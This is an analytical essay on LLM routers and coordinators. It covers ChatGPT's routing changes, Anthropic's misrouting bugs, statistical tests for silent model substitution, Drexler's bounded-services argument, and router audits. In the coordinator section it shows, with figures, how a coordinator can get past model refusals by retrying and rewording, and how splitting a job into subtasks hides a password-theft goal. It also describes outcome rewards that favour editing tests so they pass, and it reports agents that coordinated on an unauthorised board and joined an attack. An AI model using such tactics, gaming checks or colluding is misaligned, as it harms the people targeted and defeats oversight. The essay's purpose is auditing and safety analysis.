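The router that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 shows how much an outsider can learn from these checks. It chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handled their requests.

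The router learned from model switches, preferred responses and measured correctness. None of these signals is a price, but OpenAI could have controlled cost elsewhere, for example with a threshold. Nobody outside the company can calculate an equivalent of λ from this description.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that after the launch, people lost their favourite models, developers complained of worse performance, and some users suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. OpenAI said that the routing had been buggy and that it had fixed the fault. It also restored an older model, GPT-4o, for Pro users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could now choose a mode themselves.

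Fixing a bug wouldn't have satisfied the people who missed GPT-4o, because they objected to OpenAI's decision to choose for them. Other explanations had little to do with a bug or that decision. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models, which would cause contradictions, but couldn't confirm it. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4, in which case even a perfect router would have disappointed people.

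Some evidence counts against the router being purely a way to save money. The Decoder reports Altman's figures from shortly after launch, which show that use of reasoning models, which cost more to run, had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers. But these are the company's own numbers, and they don't show whether the right requests got the extra reasoning, since sending random requests to the reasoning model could have produced the same rise.

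### The removal for free and Go users

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost in its headline, but also quotes OpenAI's release note, which presents the change as a way "to maximize choice".

| Explanation | Who gave it | Cause it would suggest |
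|---|---|---|
| The change maximizes choice | OpenAI's release note | Users rejected automatic selection |
| Free and Go users prefer ordinary chat | OpenAI, to WIRED | The proxy left out something users wanted, perhaps speed |
| Waiting for reasoning models reduced daily use | An unnamed source | The proxy missed one of OpenAI's own aims |
| Reasoning models cost too much | The Decoder and Gizmodo, as their own interpretation | OpenAI decided to spend less |

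The explanation about choice is the weakest. Free users could still select the reasoning model by hand after the router was removed, but making the router optional would have given them more choice. Hardly any of them are likely to select the model by hand. Fewer than 1% of free users were using reasoning models before the router arrived, so if they returned to their old habits, at least six in seven of those who had been getting one would stop using it.

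The other three explanations are harder to separate, and they may all be true. OpenAI removed the router only where users pay little or nothing. That fits a concern about cost, since OpenAI might have removed it from every plan if delay were the whole problem. But delay could also explain the choice, because users who pay more may ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users when the technology improved, which fits either explanation.

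OpenAI could settle much of this with records it probably has, by checking whether people whose questions went to the reasoning model stopped using ChatGPT at a higher rate than others. If they did, delay is a good explanation for their leaving; if not, that explanation is much weaker. Outsiders have only an anonymous claim about daily use, which WIRED reported and The Decoder repeated, and that isn't enough to tell a flawed proxy from a decision to save money.

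### People in distress

The removal also ended a safety measure for free and Go users. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had begun testing a system that, when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

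Many paying users were furious about being moved off the model they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. A reasonable system could cause this. To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of messages come from people in distress, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it will reroute 70 from people in distress and 495 from everyone else, so about seven in eight rerouted messages didn't need the extra care. The users rejected an objective that put caution ahead of their choice of model, but OpenAI may still have been right to pursue it.

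OpenAI justified dropping this routing for free and Go users on the grounds that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. That is relevant, but a better default doesn't make the router useless. Suppose the old default handled 80% of conversations with people in distress well, the new one handles 90% well, and the reasoning model manages 95%. With the same detector as before:

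| System | Conversations handled well |
|---|---|
| Old default with routing | 90.5% |
| New default without routing | 90.0% |
| New default with routing | 93.5% |

OpenAI could truthfully say that the new default was almost as safe as the old system, even though people in distress got responses that scored 3.5 points lower than they could have. Judging the decision would require comparing GPT-5.2 Instant with the reasoning model on the conversations that the router used to redirect.

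A formula that treats all failures alike would justify the removal. With success rates of 90% for the small model and 95% for the large one, and the costs and λ from the tax example, the small model scores 0.71 and the large model 0.56. The large model scores higher if a failure with a person in distress counts as at least 4.75 times as bad as an ordinary one. Most people would surely consider it worse than that, so an operator who uses the ordinary formula here has probably overlooked something it cares about.

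### How ChatGPT chooses now

OpenAI has since withdrawn much of ChatGPT's automatic routing. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the quick Instant mode could still pass a complex request to Thinking, and users could turn this off. Requests switched automatically didn't count towards the limits on choosing Thinking by hand, so subscribers had a reason to like the router even when they could choose Thinking themselves.

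OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the models. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now produced both quick and long answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who used a slider to set how much it reasoned. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that automatic switching to Thinking ended for those plans on 14 September, but give no reason. The October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that typing "think harder" won't raise the reasoning level. On these plans, the subscriber now makes the trade-off between quality, cost and delay, within limits that OpenAI sets.

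As of late November, OpenAI still offered Business customers a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are also moved automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. This is a written rule, so an auditor can check it by reading it. In March, Enterprise customers could make a mini model the default for automatic routing. If they did, it was the customer who decided to save money.

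It is less clear whether ChatGPT switches models for safety on Plus and Pro. OpenAI said in its September release notes and October help page that ChatGPT could still do so. The late November version of the help page omits this, which could mean that the switching has stopped or only that someone shortened the page.

Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions, but it runs on the same small model family as their ordinary chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised OpenAI for giving free users no access to its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that the new free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better than the one it replaced. Both points are correct. If the purpose was to save money, OpenAI did it without a router, by changing which models a plan includes.

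### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Anthropic had a very different kind of routing problem, starting at about the time of the GPT-5 launch. Users of its Claude models complained about worse answers in August and early September 2025, and the company published a postmortem later in September. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the problem as three overlapping bugs. One was a routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. According to the postmortem, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers then raised the share to 16% at the worst point on 31 August.

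This fails the first check in the table, because the requests didn't go where Anthropic's rules should have sent them. No learned router had compared the models and chosen a cheap one. Anthropic said, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the symptoms support it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists odd characters and broken code among the effects of the other bugs, and it is hard to see how either would save money.

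How the trouble began and ended also suggests a fault. It grew after a technical change, and in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported finding the causes and deploying fixes by 12 September, then closed the incident on the 17th. By contrast, when OpenAI removed its router in December, the change applied to whole subscription plans, came with a release note, and stayed in place. Someone who can't see the logs can use these patterns as clues, though a policy can also start with a software update.

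Anthropic also admitted that it took too long to notice the faults. The faults affected users during those weeks even though Anthropic didn't intend to cut quality, and an operator that checks only its objective would miss a problem like this.

### Checking which model answered

Sometimes a user picks a model by name and suspects that another one answered. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Issue: Silent model downgrade*, a subscriber reported that requests for the Pro version of GPT-5.6 were going to a 5.5 mini model, and cited a log of the browser's network traffic. Nobody has verified this. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI explained that the company may temporarily limit paying customers' access to some models because of account activity, so what users took for a bug was at least partly a policy. The reply gave no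 details of the account checks.

Users can't reliably identify the model by asking the chatbot, which can only repeat what its training or instructions contain. A label in a network log is better evidence, but it comes from the operator's own software. Tone is also becoming a less useful clue to which model answered. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it wanted Instant and Thinking to feel like the same model taking more or less time.

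A stronger method is to send many test questions to the service and to a copy of the model that one trusts, then compare the answers. Suppose the large model gets 90% of a set of questions right and the small model 50%. If the service secretly sends a share s of the requests to the small model, its success rate will be

0.90 − 0.40s

If the tester requires a gap of three standard errors, chance is an unlikely explanation. With n questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/n), assuming the large model's rate is known.

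| Share going to the small model | Expected success | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.0% | about 80 |
| 16% | 83.6% | about 200 |
| 5% | 88.0% | about 2,000 |
| 0.8% | 89.7% | about 79,000 |

Halving the share of affected requests quadruples the number of questions needed to detect the problem. If Anthropic's misrouted requests had suffered the same 40-point drop, an outsider could have found the problem with a few hundred questions at its peak, but would have needed tens of thousands when it began. Comparing the answers' wording as well as their correctness may reduce these numbers.

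A difference in test results doesn't prove that the supplier substituted another model. The supplier may have updated the model, changed its hidden instructions or stored its parameters less precisely to save memory. The tester also has to know what the service promised. OpenAI's October release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free and Go users, while its late November help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna, so a careful tester of the free service who relied on the wrong page could mistake the correct model for a substitute.

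Such a test also won't reveal a motive. Suppose the success rate is 80% on 500 questions run at the busiest hour and 90% on 500 run at night. Chance is then a very unlikely explanation, and it becomes more plausible that the operator has a policy of using cheaper models under heavy load. But an overloaded server that fails and passes its requests to a backup would produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires the operator's logs or a staff member who will explain the rule.

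### Whether "misaligned" is the right word

Calling a router misaligned doesn't specify whose aims it fails to serve. In the first example, at λ = 0.2 and with accurate predictions, the router does what its operator wants. The conflict is between the operator and the users, so the small model would still answer those requests even if every technical problem in alignment were solved.

It is still reasonable to call such a router "misaligned", as long as the speaker adds "with its users". Users may depend on the product without being able to see λ, and for them a system that steadily gives up their interests to save money is misaligned in the sense that matters. But "misaligned" alone can make a business decision sound like an unsolved research problem, which is convenient for the operator. It can also lead critics to ask for better training when they should be asking for disclosure, a choice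 of settings or a different contract.

"Misaligned" best describes a router trained on a flawed proxy. Such a router chooses models according to what its labels reward, and its operator would object to the result if they knew about it. A router that mispredicts is inaccurate, and one whose requests reach the wrong server is broken. These faults can do as much harm as a bad objective, but neither is evidence that the router has one.

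Operators often fall between these cases because they have never worked out what their settings imply. Someone may choose λ = 0.2 because the average success rate looked fine on a chart, without realising that this means refusing to pay 63 cents for a correct answer about tax. The test is to show the operator those figures, along with the groups that lose most. If the operator then changes λ, the original objective didn't express the operator's aims, but if the operator keeps it, the setting is a deliberate decision that the operator should be ready to defend to the users.

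## Judging when a router has become an agent that coordinates others

So far, the router's work has mostly ended once it picked a model. In some products, the component that picks the models also gives them instructions, reads their output and decides whether to continue. Here, "coordinator" means anything that assigns work to models, from a one-shot router to an orchestrator. An auditor needs to know where on that range a product falls, because checking a classifier is very different from checking something that pursues a result. Researchers argued about a similar question in 2019, when Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many limited services instead of one powerful agent.

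### Bounded services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that improves itself and acts in the world to achieve long-term goals. The alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a collection of services that each do one kind of task, such as translating text or designing aircraft parts. The collection is comprehensive because developing a new service is also a task, so if no service can do some job, the development services build one that can. Drexler argues that the services together could do everything a single general AI could, without any of them needing a general goal.

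Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for a particular task, within set bounds on its resources and time. An introductory page, *AI Services (CAIS)*, contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The bounds apply to the task, so a service can still have broad knowledge. A translator may need to know a lot of chemistry, psychology and history to translate a difficult book, but its task ends when it has produced the translation.

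Drexler thinks optimizing such a system harder can make it safer, because any effort it spends outside its task counts as waste. Similarly, a car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler acknowledges that this argument depends on an objective that is bounded and penalizes resource use.

A one-shot router easily meets the definition of a service, and Drexler described something close to one. He suggested that a system with thousands of services could match tasks to them by embedding both in a shared space, where the services nearest to a task would be the best candidates. The embedding could record the subject, how quickly the user needs an answer, and whether the task calls for a large or small model. This is much like nearest-neighbour routing, except that it compares a request with the services themselves instead of with past requests.

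### Services that plan and manage

A job like developing a drug involves many tasks that depend on one another, so it takes more than matching one task to one service. Drexler expects services to do much of the managing too, with some coordinating others. He expects developers to train some of these managers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results.

Planning can be a bounded task too. Drexler's example is an engineering design system in which one service discusses with the user what to build, another turns the conversation into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The system produces a document of proposals, which people then look at. None of the services has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

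Drexler also expects people to keep control of the most important decisions. Missile defence and high-frequency trading happen too fast for human control, so competition will push people to hand such tactical decisions to AI. In strategy, the quality of a decision matters more than its speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. Drexler thinks senior people will want to keep that authority, since giving it up would be a serious risk for little gain.

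This is less reassuring about a product that coordinates models. Its decisions are mostly small and fast, so by Drexler's own reasoning operators will be under pressure to leave them to software. Suppose a small service handles 1,000 tasks a day and a person needs two minutes to read the plan for each one. Reading all the plans would take 33 hours a day, the full working time of more than four people, and most operators won't pay for that.

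Another of Drexler's arguments weakens when every request and reply passes through a single coordinator. Drexler says that a group of services is structurally different from a single agent because people can choose which member to talk to. They can take the same question to a competitor, or ask one service to criticize another's proposal. With a single coordinator, the user no longer has that choice. The coordinator may also choose the critic. If its reward depends on the critic's approval, it has an incentive to choose a lenient one, much as some orchestrators described earlier favoured a coder that cheated.

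Drexler doesn't claim that services are safe by nature. People could combine them into a general agent, and interacting services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. That is probably right, but an auditor still has to decide how to treat a particular system.

### The objection that agency returns in the planner

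In the comments on Rohin Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't just "take a plan maker, connect it to a plan executer" and put them on the internet to call other services as needed. Each part could be a bounded service, with the plan maker stopping once it had written a plan and the executer stopping once it had carried the plan out. Together, though, they would act in the world to achieve whatever goal the plan served.

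A plan could be dangerous even if the plan maker wanted nothing. Dai saw no reason why a bounded plan maker, asked for a plan to cure cancer, couldn't produce one that caused human extinction or involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. People could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a powerful system could remove this review and have the plan maker write directly for machines.

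Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then be one level up, in the plan instead of in the service. People can read a plan and compare it with a model of what humans approve of, whereas a single opaque agent might have no readable plan and might resist changes to its goal. Shah also pointed out that nobody would have trained Dai's combined system as a whole towards one long-term goal, since its goal would depend on what people asked for. But Shah admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem, and couldn't really say why dangerous aims should be easier to deal with in a plan.

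Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, McCluskey thought it more likely that senior decision makers would have a service that could plan for such goals and would restrict access to it. On his first interpretation, safety depends heavily on who divides up the work, because people can refuse a bad subtask if they choose the subtasks themselves but may not see the list until the work is done if a coordinator chooses them.

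Some commenters expected competition to favour agents anyway. One cited an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen. In Shah's paraphrase, agents will outcompete tools because they can optimize things tools can't, such as their own thinking. Shah replied that in Drexler's model, separate services would improve the thinking. But Shah still expected systems trained as a whole to eventually outperform systems assembled from parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

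Another commenter suggested that the choice between the two might not be sharp. A translator and a keyboard's auto-correction could both use the same language service and send their errors back to improve it. Training would then cross the boundaries between services. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that people would find it harder to interpret what the services passed to one another.

Drexler answered some of this by email, and Shah posted extracts. Drexler thought that people overrate unified agents because of "an illusion of simplicity". A single agent still has to divide up and coordinate the work, but it seems simple because its mechanism is hidden. Drexler also wrote that flexible computation for a bounded task seemed "simply useful", however far ahead the system planned. Shah's remaining worry was that an opaque service might contain an optimizer of its own, like the mesa-optimizers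 discussed earlier.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson (2019) interprets Drexler as making a claim about how lumpy tasks are, meaning how much of a large job comes in big pieces that can't usefully be divided. If jobs divide easily, as Drexler expects, each service can be narrow and easy to check, but a person or system then has to decide what the pieces are, who does each one and how they fit together. The further jobs can be divided, the more the result depends on this coordinator.

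Another reason to take Dai's objection seriously is that the operator of a product built from other companies' models usually can't retrain those models. If the operator wants to train the product on final results, the coordinator may be the only part it can change, and all of the training will go into the coordinator. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor this way.

### Properties that make the objection apply

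A coordinator's ability to detect that it isn't getting a result and respond is a more useful test of whether it is an agent than its ability to assign work, which is too broad a criterion. Five properties are relevant to this test: memory across steps, reward for the final outcome, the ability to write instructions, the ability to create subtasks, and control over when to stop.

Memory lets a coordinator respond to what has already happened. Shah points out that a trained system with external memory could carry out a planning process that was separate from its training. Much simpler uses of memory can also cause trouble. Suppose a pool has four models, and each refuses some dangerous request 90% of the time, independently of the others. A one-shot router will get an answer 10% of the time. A coordinator that remembers which models have refused, and asks another one each time, will get an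 answer

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

of the time. None of the models has become less careful.

Rewarding a coordinator for the final outcome gives it a reason to persist like this, if its training counts a refusal as a failure. It also gives the coordinator a reason to prepare. Suppose a coordinator can have one model write extra tests before another model fixes a bug. Ordering the tests reduces its reward by 0.05 but raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. If the coordinator gets a separate reward for the immediate result of each step, ordering the tests only reduces its reward. If it gets a reward of 1 for final success, ordering them raises its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.75.

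That is what the operator wants. But suppose a model could instead, for the same cost, edit the existing tests so that they passed 95% of the time. The expected reward would then be 0.90, and the coordinator would learn to order the edit. Training on final outcomes rewards useful and harmful preparation alike, so the operator needs another way to tell them apart.

The K-fold limit on a one-shot router doesn't apply to a coordinator that can write instructions. The coordinator can also reword a request that a model has refused. If rewording raised each model's chance of answering from 10% to 30%, the chance of getting an answer from at least one of the four models would rise from 34% to 76%.

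Splitting a job into subtasks can hide its purpose from the models that do it. Imagine a coordinator that has to get a rival company's price list. It asks one model to collect staff email addresses, a second to write a polite message from an IT department, and a third to build a login page. Each request has innocent uses, so each model may well agree. A model that saw all three together would be more likely to recognize an attempt to steal passwords. Drexler counts dividing a system into parts as an aid to inspection, and it often is, but only for someone who can see how the parts fit together.

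A coordinator that decides when to stop has no fixed bound on its time, so it doesn't meet that part of the definition of a service. Someone can impose a bound from outside, for example by allowing only two calls per request. In the example with four cautious models, that limit would cut the chance of getting an answer without rewording from 34% to 19%.

Having some of these properties doesn't make a system dangerous. One commenter on Shah's summary gave the example of Google Maps, which plans a route but can get around only the obstacles its map can represent. People sensibly think of it as a tool, since it can only suggest a route. The same five properties matter much more in a coordinator whose models can send email, spend money or change files.

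### One-shot routers and trained coordinators

Router-R1, which Haozhen Zhang, Tao Feng and Jiaxuan You introduced in 2025, has all five properties. The router is a language model. It reasons in writing, sends a question to a model in its pool, adds the reply to its context, and then either sends another question or answers the user. Its training reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, with further terms for cost and correct formatting.

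The table compares it with a one-shot router, the basic version of the Conductor, and a router that picks a model at every step of a long session and is rewarded for the session's outcome.

| | One-shot router | Router used at every step | Router-R1 | Basic Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across steps | No | If it sees the session's history | Yes | No, it plans everything at the start |
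| Reward for the final outcome | Only for the result of its one choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes instructions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creates subtasks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decides when to stop | No | No | Yes | Only in advance, by choosing the number of steps |

The router used at every step differs from a one-shot router because its reward favors choices that help at later steps, and its choices can compound, as the K^T limit showed. The two are easy to confuse because both output only the name of a model. If an operator changes a router's reward from the result of each request to the result of the whole session, the operator should treat the router as a new system, even if the code that picks the model stays the same.

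Shah's argument about readable plans fits the basic Conductor quite well, because its whole plan exists before any model starts work, and a person or another program can read the plan and reject it. Router-R1 chooses each question after reading the last reply, so no complete plan exists until the work is over. The later version of the Conductor, which can replan, has the same drawback to a lesser degree. Responding to results is a large part of what makes a coordinator useful, but it also removes the most convenient time to check the whole plan, which is before the work starts.

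Rewards can affect how long a coordinator persists. xRouter, another router trained by reinforcement learning, can answer a request itself or call one or more other models. It gets no reward without success, and a cheap success earns more than an expensive one. A simplified version of such a reward is

reward = s·(1 − c)

where s is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and c is the total cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The obvious alternative is s − c, which charges for failures as well. Suppose a coordinator has already spent 0.4 without success, and one more attempt would cost 0.3 and have a 20% chance of working.

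| Reward | Expected reward for stopping | Expected reward for one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| s − c | −0.40 | 0.20 − 0.70 = **−0.50** |
| s·(1 − c) | 0 | 0.20 × 0.30 = **0.06** |

With s − c, the coordinator does better by stopping. With s·(1 − c), spending reduces its reward only if it succeeds, so another attempt is worthwhile whenever there is some chance of success and the total cost would stay below 1. This is useful if the task is hard but possible. If the task has no honest solution, like the problems with a faulty test in Vaid's experiments, the coordinator gets no reward for stopping to explain, but it does get one for passing the test dishonestly.

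Penalizing failures may teach a coordinator to give up at once on hard tasks, and it still leaves a reward for cheating that passes. A cap on the number of calls is simpler and limits persistence directly, though it will also cut off some honest work.

Training on outcomes with reinforcement learning raised the score of Maestro, another trained coordinator, from 52.7% to 70.1%. But extra training barely helped the one-shot routers that Lu and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the tests and kinds of training differed. Still, it suggests that a coordinator can raise whatever its operator measures much more than a one-shot router can, and can do more harm if that measure is flawed.

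These properties also don't guarantee skill. The xRouter paper reports difficulty getting sophisticated coordination out of small open models. A coordinator might have every property in the table and in practice send each request to one model and return the answer. An auditor should therefore check logs of what the coordinator does as well as what its design allows. If it has never created a subtask, the operator could remove that ability without losing much.

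### Coordinators that plan nothing

The objection to Drexler is too broad if it means that anything that assigns work must become an agent. One of Drexler's own examples, a translation system containing thousands of small networks called experts, shows why. A managerial component reads each fragment of a sentence and sends it to several experts. During training, the experts came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had specified those roles.

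The managerial component constantly makes choices that the quality of the translation depends on. But when the system is in use, the component cannot detect a bad translation or respond to one. A one-shot router can't detect or respond to a bad result either. It coordinates models only by deciding which of them runs, and it has no plan for what they should achieve. Some of the formal definitions discussed earlier count a router and its retraining process together as an agent, but that agent includes the operator's staff and acts over weeks or months.

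A product with a one-shot router may still contain an agent, because the router may send requests to one. If a user asks for a new feature and the router picks a coding model that works for an hour, writes notes to itself and runs commands, the auditor should apply the five properties to the coding model. The router only decided which agent got the job, but that decision still matters if one agent is much more careful than another.

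### Agents without a coordinator

Agency can also appear in a system that has no coordinator. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation. Without a router or orchestrator, they had organized through an unauthorized message board, and many had joined an attack on another company's systems.

A message board can do much of what a coordinator does. Posts can outlast the agent that wrote them, which gives the group a memory. One agent can post an instruction or propose a subtask, and others can take it up. Some agents may come to lead the rest, but an auditor who looked only at the component meant to assign the work would find nothing wrong with it.

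The incident counts against Drexler's view that deceptive collusion among AI systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions. A shared place to write seems to have been a large part of what the agents needed. In Drexler's defence, the CAIS model relies on controlling what information each service receives, and here the isolation had failed. These were also capable agents from the start, so the incident doesn't show that a collection of translators and classifiers would organize itself.

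An operator could have the same problem with an ordinary router. Suppose a coding service uses a one-shot router, and every model in its pool can read and edit the same file of project notes. Of the five properties, the router has only a reward for its single choice. But the file gives the models a shared memory, and one model can use it to leave instructions or a list of unfinished tasks for the next. If the operator clears the file between projects, the models lose most of that memory. If the operator makes the file read-only, the models can't use it to give one another instructions, though they may still be able to do so in code comments.

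## Auditing a router before and after deployment

The operator has to set the pass mark before anyone tests a router, because an operator who has already seen the scores can choose a mark that a favourite router clears. The operator then freezes the candidate routers, tests them on fresh requests and compares the winner with a single model. Next, the operator tests performance for particular groups of users and on unfamiliar requests, and then checks live traffic for as long as the router is in use.

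### Setting the standard and freezing the candidates

*When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that sets a maximum failure rate among the requests a system answers and a minimum share of requests it must answer. The paper's routers can decline requests, so without the minimum share, a router could keep its failure rate low by answering only easy questions.

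The standard also has to specify which failures count. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) counts a failure against the router only if the cheap model got a question wrong and the expensive one got it right. Suppose the cheap model fails on 30 of 100 requests, and the expensive model fails on 20 of those 30. If the router sends everything to the cheap model, users see 30 failures, but routing caused only 10 of them. An operator needs the total of 30 to judge the product and the 10 to judge the router.

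Freezing a candidate means fixing everything that can change its choices, including its parameters, the cost weight λ and the exact versions of the models in the pool. The operator also divides the available requests into one set for building the candidates, one for the audit and one held back until the end. The requests should be the operator's own where possible. *Who Routes the Router* criticises existing router benchmarks for their limited range of tasks and unbalanced pools.

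### The cheapest router that passes

An operator with several frozen candidates will naturally pick the cheapest one that meets the standard. Hu, Zhan and colleagues simulated this decision with stored answers from RouterBench, covering 19 families of tasks. They repeated the simulation with 20 random divisions of the data and six standards, which allowed failure rates of 30%, 50% or 70%. At least one candidate passed the audit in 91.82% of cases. In those cases, they tested the cheapest passing candidate on held-out requests, and it failed the standard 32.22% of the time.

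Suppose, for example, that the standard allows a 30% failure rate and ten candidates each have a true rate of 33%. In an audit of 400 requests, each candidate has about an 11% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 69%. Candidates tested on the same requests tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 11%.

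This is a Goodhart effect, even if none of the routers searches for anything, because the operator selects among them using the audit score as a proxy. Choosing among routers that pass favours those that scored well by luck, as in the optimizer's curse. Choosing the cheapest makes this worse, because cheap routers tend to use weaker models or decline more requests, and so are closer to failing the audit.

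A separate check prevents fewer bad deployments than one might expect. When Hu, Zhan and colleagues chose a router on one sample and then checked it on another, 21.08% of deployments still broke the standard. The second sample removes the bias from selecting a router for a lucky score, but a router just outside the standard can still pass by chance. In the example, a router with a true failure rate of 31% has about a 35% chance of passing an audit of 400 requests. If the operator requires a measured failure rate of 25% or lower, that chance falls to less than 1%, but a router with a true rate of 27%, which meets the standard, will then fail the audit about four times in five.

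Hu, Zhan and colleagues tested fixed margins like this one against their own method, MARC-P. MARC-P resamples the audit results 1,000 times to get a pessimistic estimate for each router, then requires that estimate to exceed the standard by at least five percentage points. It picks the router with the largest margin among those that qualify at close to the lowest cost. If none qualifies, the operator deploys nothing.

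| Rule for choosing a router | Cases with a deployment | Deployments that broke the standard | Cost per request (cheapest rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% | 1.0 |
| Choose first, then check on separate data | 63.00% | 21.08% | 0.7 |
| Pass by 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% | 1.4 |
| Pass by 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% | 2.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| Pass by 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% | 3.3 |

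The costs are only a rough guide, because they come from the half of the experiment that minimised average cost and the rules deployed routers in different cases. Where MARC-P and the ten-point margin both deployed a router, their costs didn't differ significantly. An operator without a statistician could therefore use a fixed margin and do nearly as well. But the right margin depends on the size of the audit. In a separate experiment, the five-point margin led to a bad deployment in 10.73% of cases when the audit used a tenth of the data, and in 3.16% when it used four tenths.

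The 32% figure probably won't carry over to other products. Twelve of the 19 task families come from a single test, MMLU, and half of the breaches were smaller than two percentage points. But learned routers have the same problem as hand-written routing rules. When Hu, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with learned nearest-neighbour routers, the cheapest one that passed broke the standard in 334 of 983 deployments. MARC-P reduced this to 31 of 828.

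### Choosing the single model to compare with

A router that meets its standard may still be no better than sending every request to one model, and that comparison can depend on how the auditor picks the model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied routers meant to send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. The main test used 393 harmful requests in seven categories, and each router was tested on categories left out of its training. The table shows how often each approach led to a harmful answer.

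| | Pools of two models | Pool of 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on the test requests | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Best single model, chosen on the training requests | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The router loses to the model in the first row and beats the one in the second. Only the second comparison is fair, because an operator can't choose a model using the results of requests that haven't arrived yet. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random, so that every category appeared in training, the choice of comparison model mattered much less, shifting the result by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

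The size of the effect is uncertain. With 44 models, it was 11.3 points when a harmful label from either of two AI judges counted, but 1.2 points when only one of those judges was used. Three of seven sets of safety tests met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance. In the results released with *LLMRouterBench* (2026), choosing the model in hindsight made no difference with the full pool. On that benchmark, several routers, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

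Routing also contributed little to the router's win over the fairly chosen model. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, depending on pool size, the router sent every test request to the model the operator would have chosen from the training data. Most of its average gain came from settling on a better single model in the remaining cases. An auditor should therefore count how often the router picks a different model from the one the operator would have chosen, because a router that never does so can be replaced by that model without changing the results.

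Confidence intervals also need a correction if the auditor uses the same questions to pick the best model and to measure a router's lead over it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* divides the permitted chance of error among all the models and routers in the comparison. On one science test, this widened the interval for the oracle router's lead from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1 points.

### User groups and unfamiliar requests

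The auditor should next break the results down by language, writing style and kind of task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested cascades that escalate when the small model's confidence in its answer is low, using questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. In the worst case, questions in one language reached the larger model 30.33 percentage points more often than questions in another. Giving each language the same escalation quota removed the gap and barely changed overall accuracy. The auditor should also compare success rates across languages, since equal access to the larger model doesn't guarantee equal results if the small model is much worse in one language.

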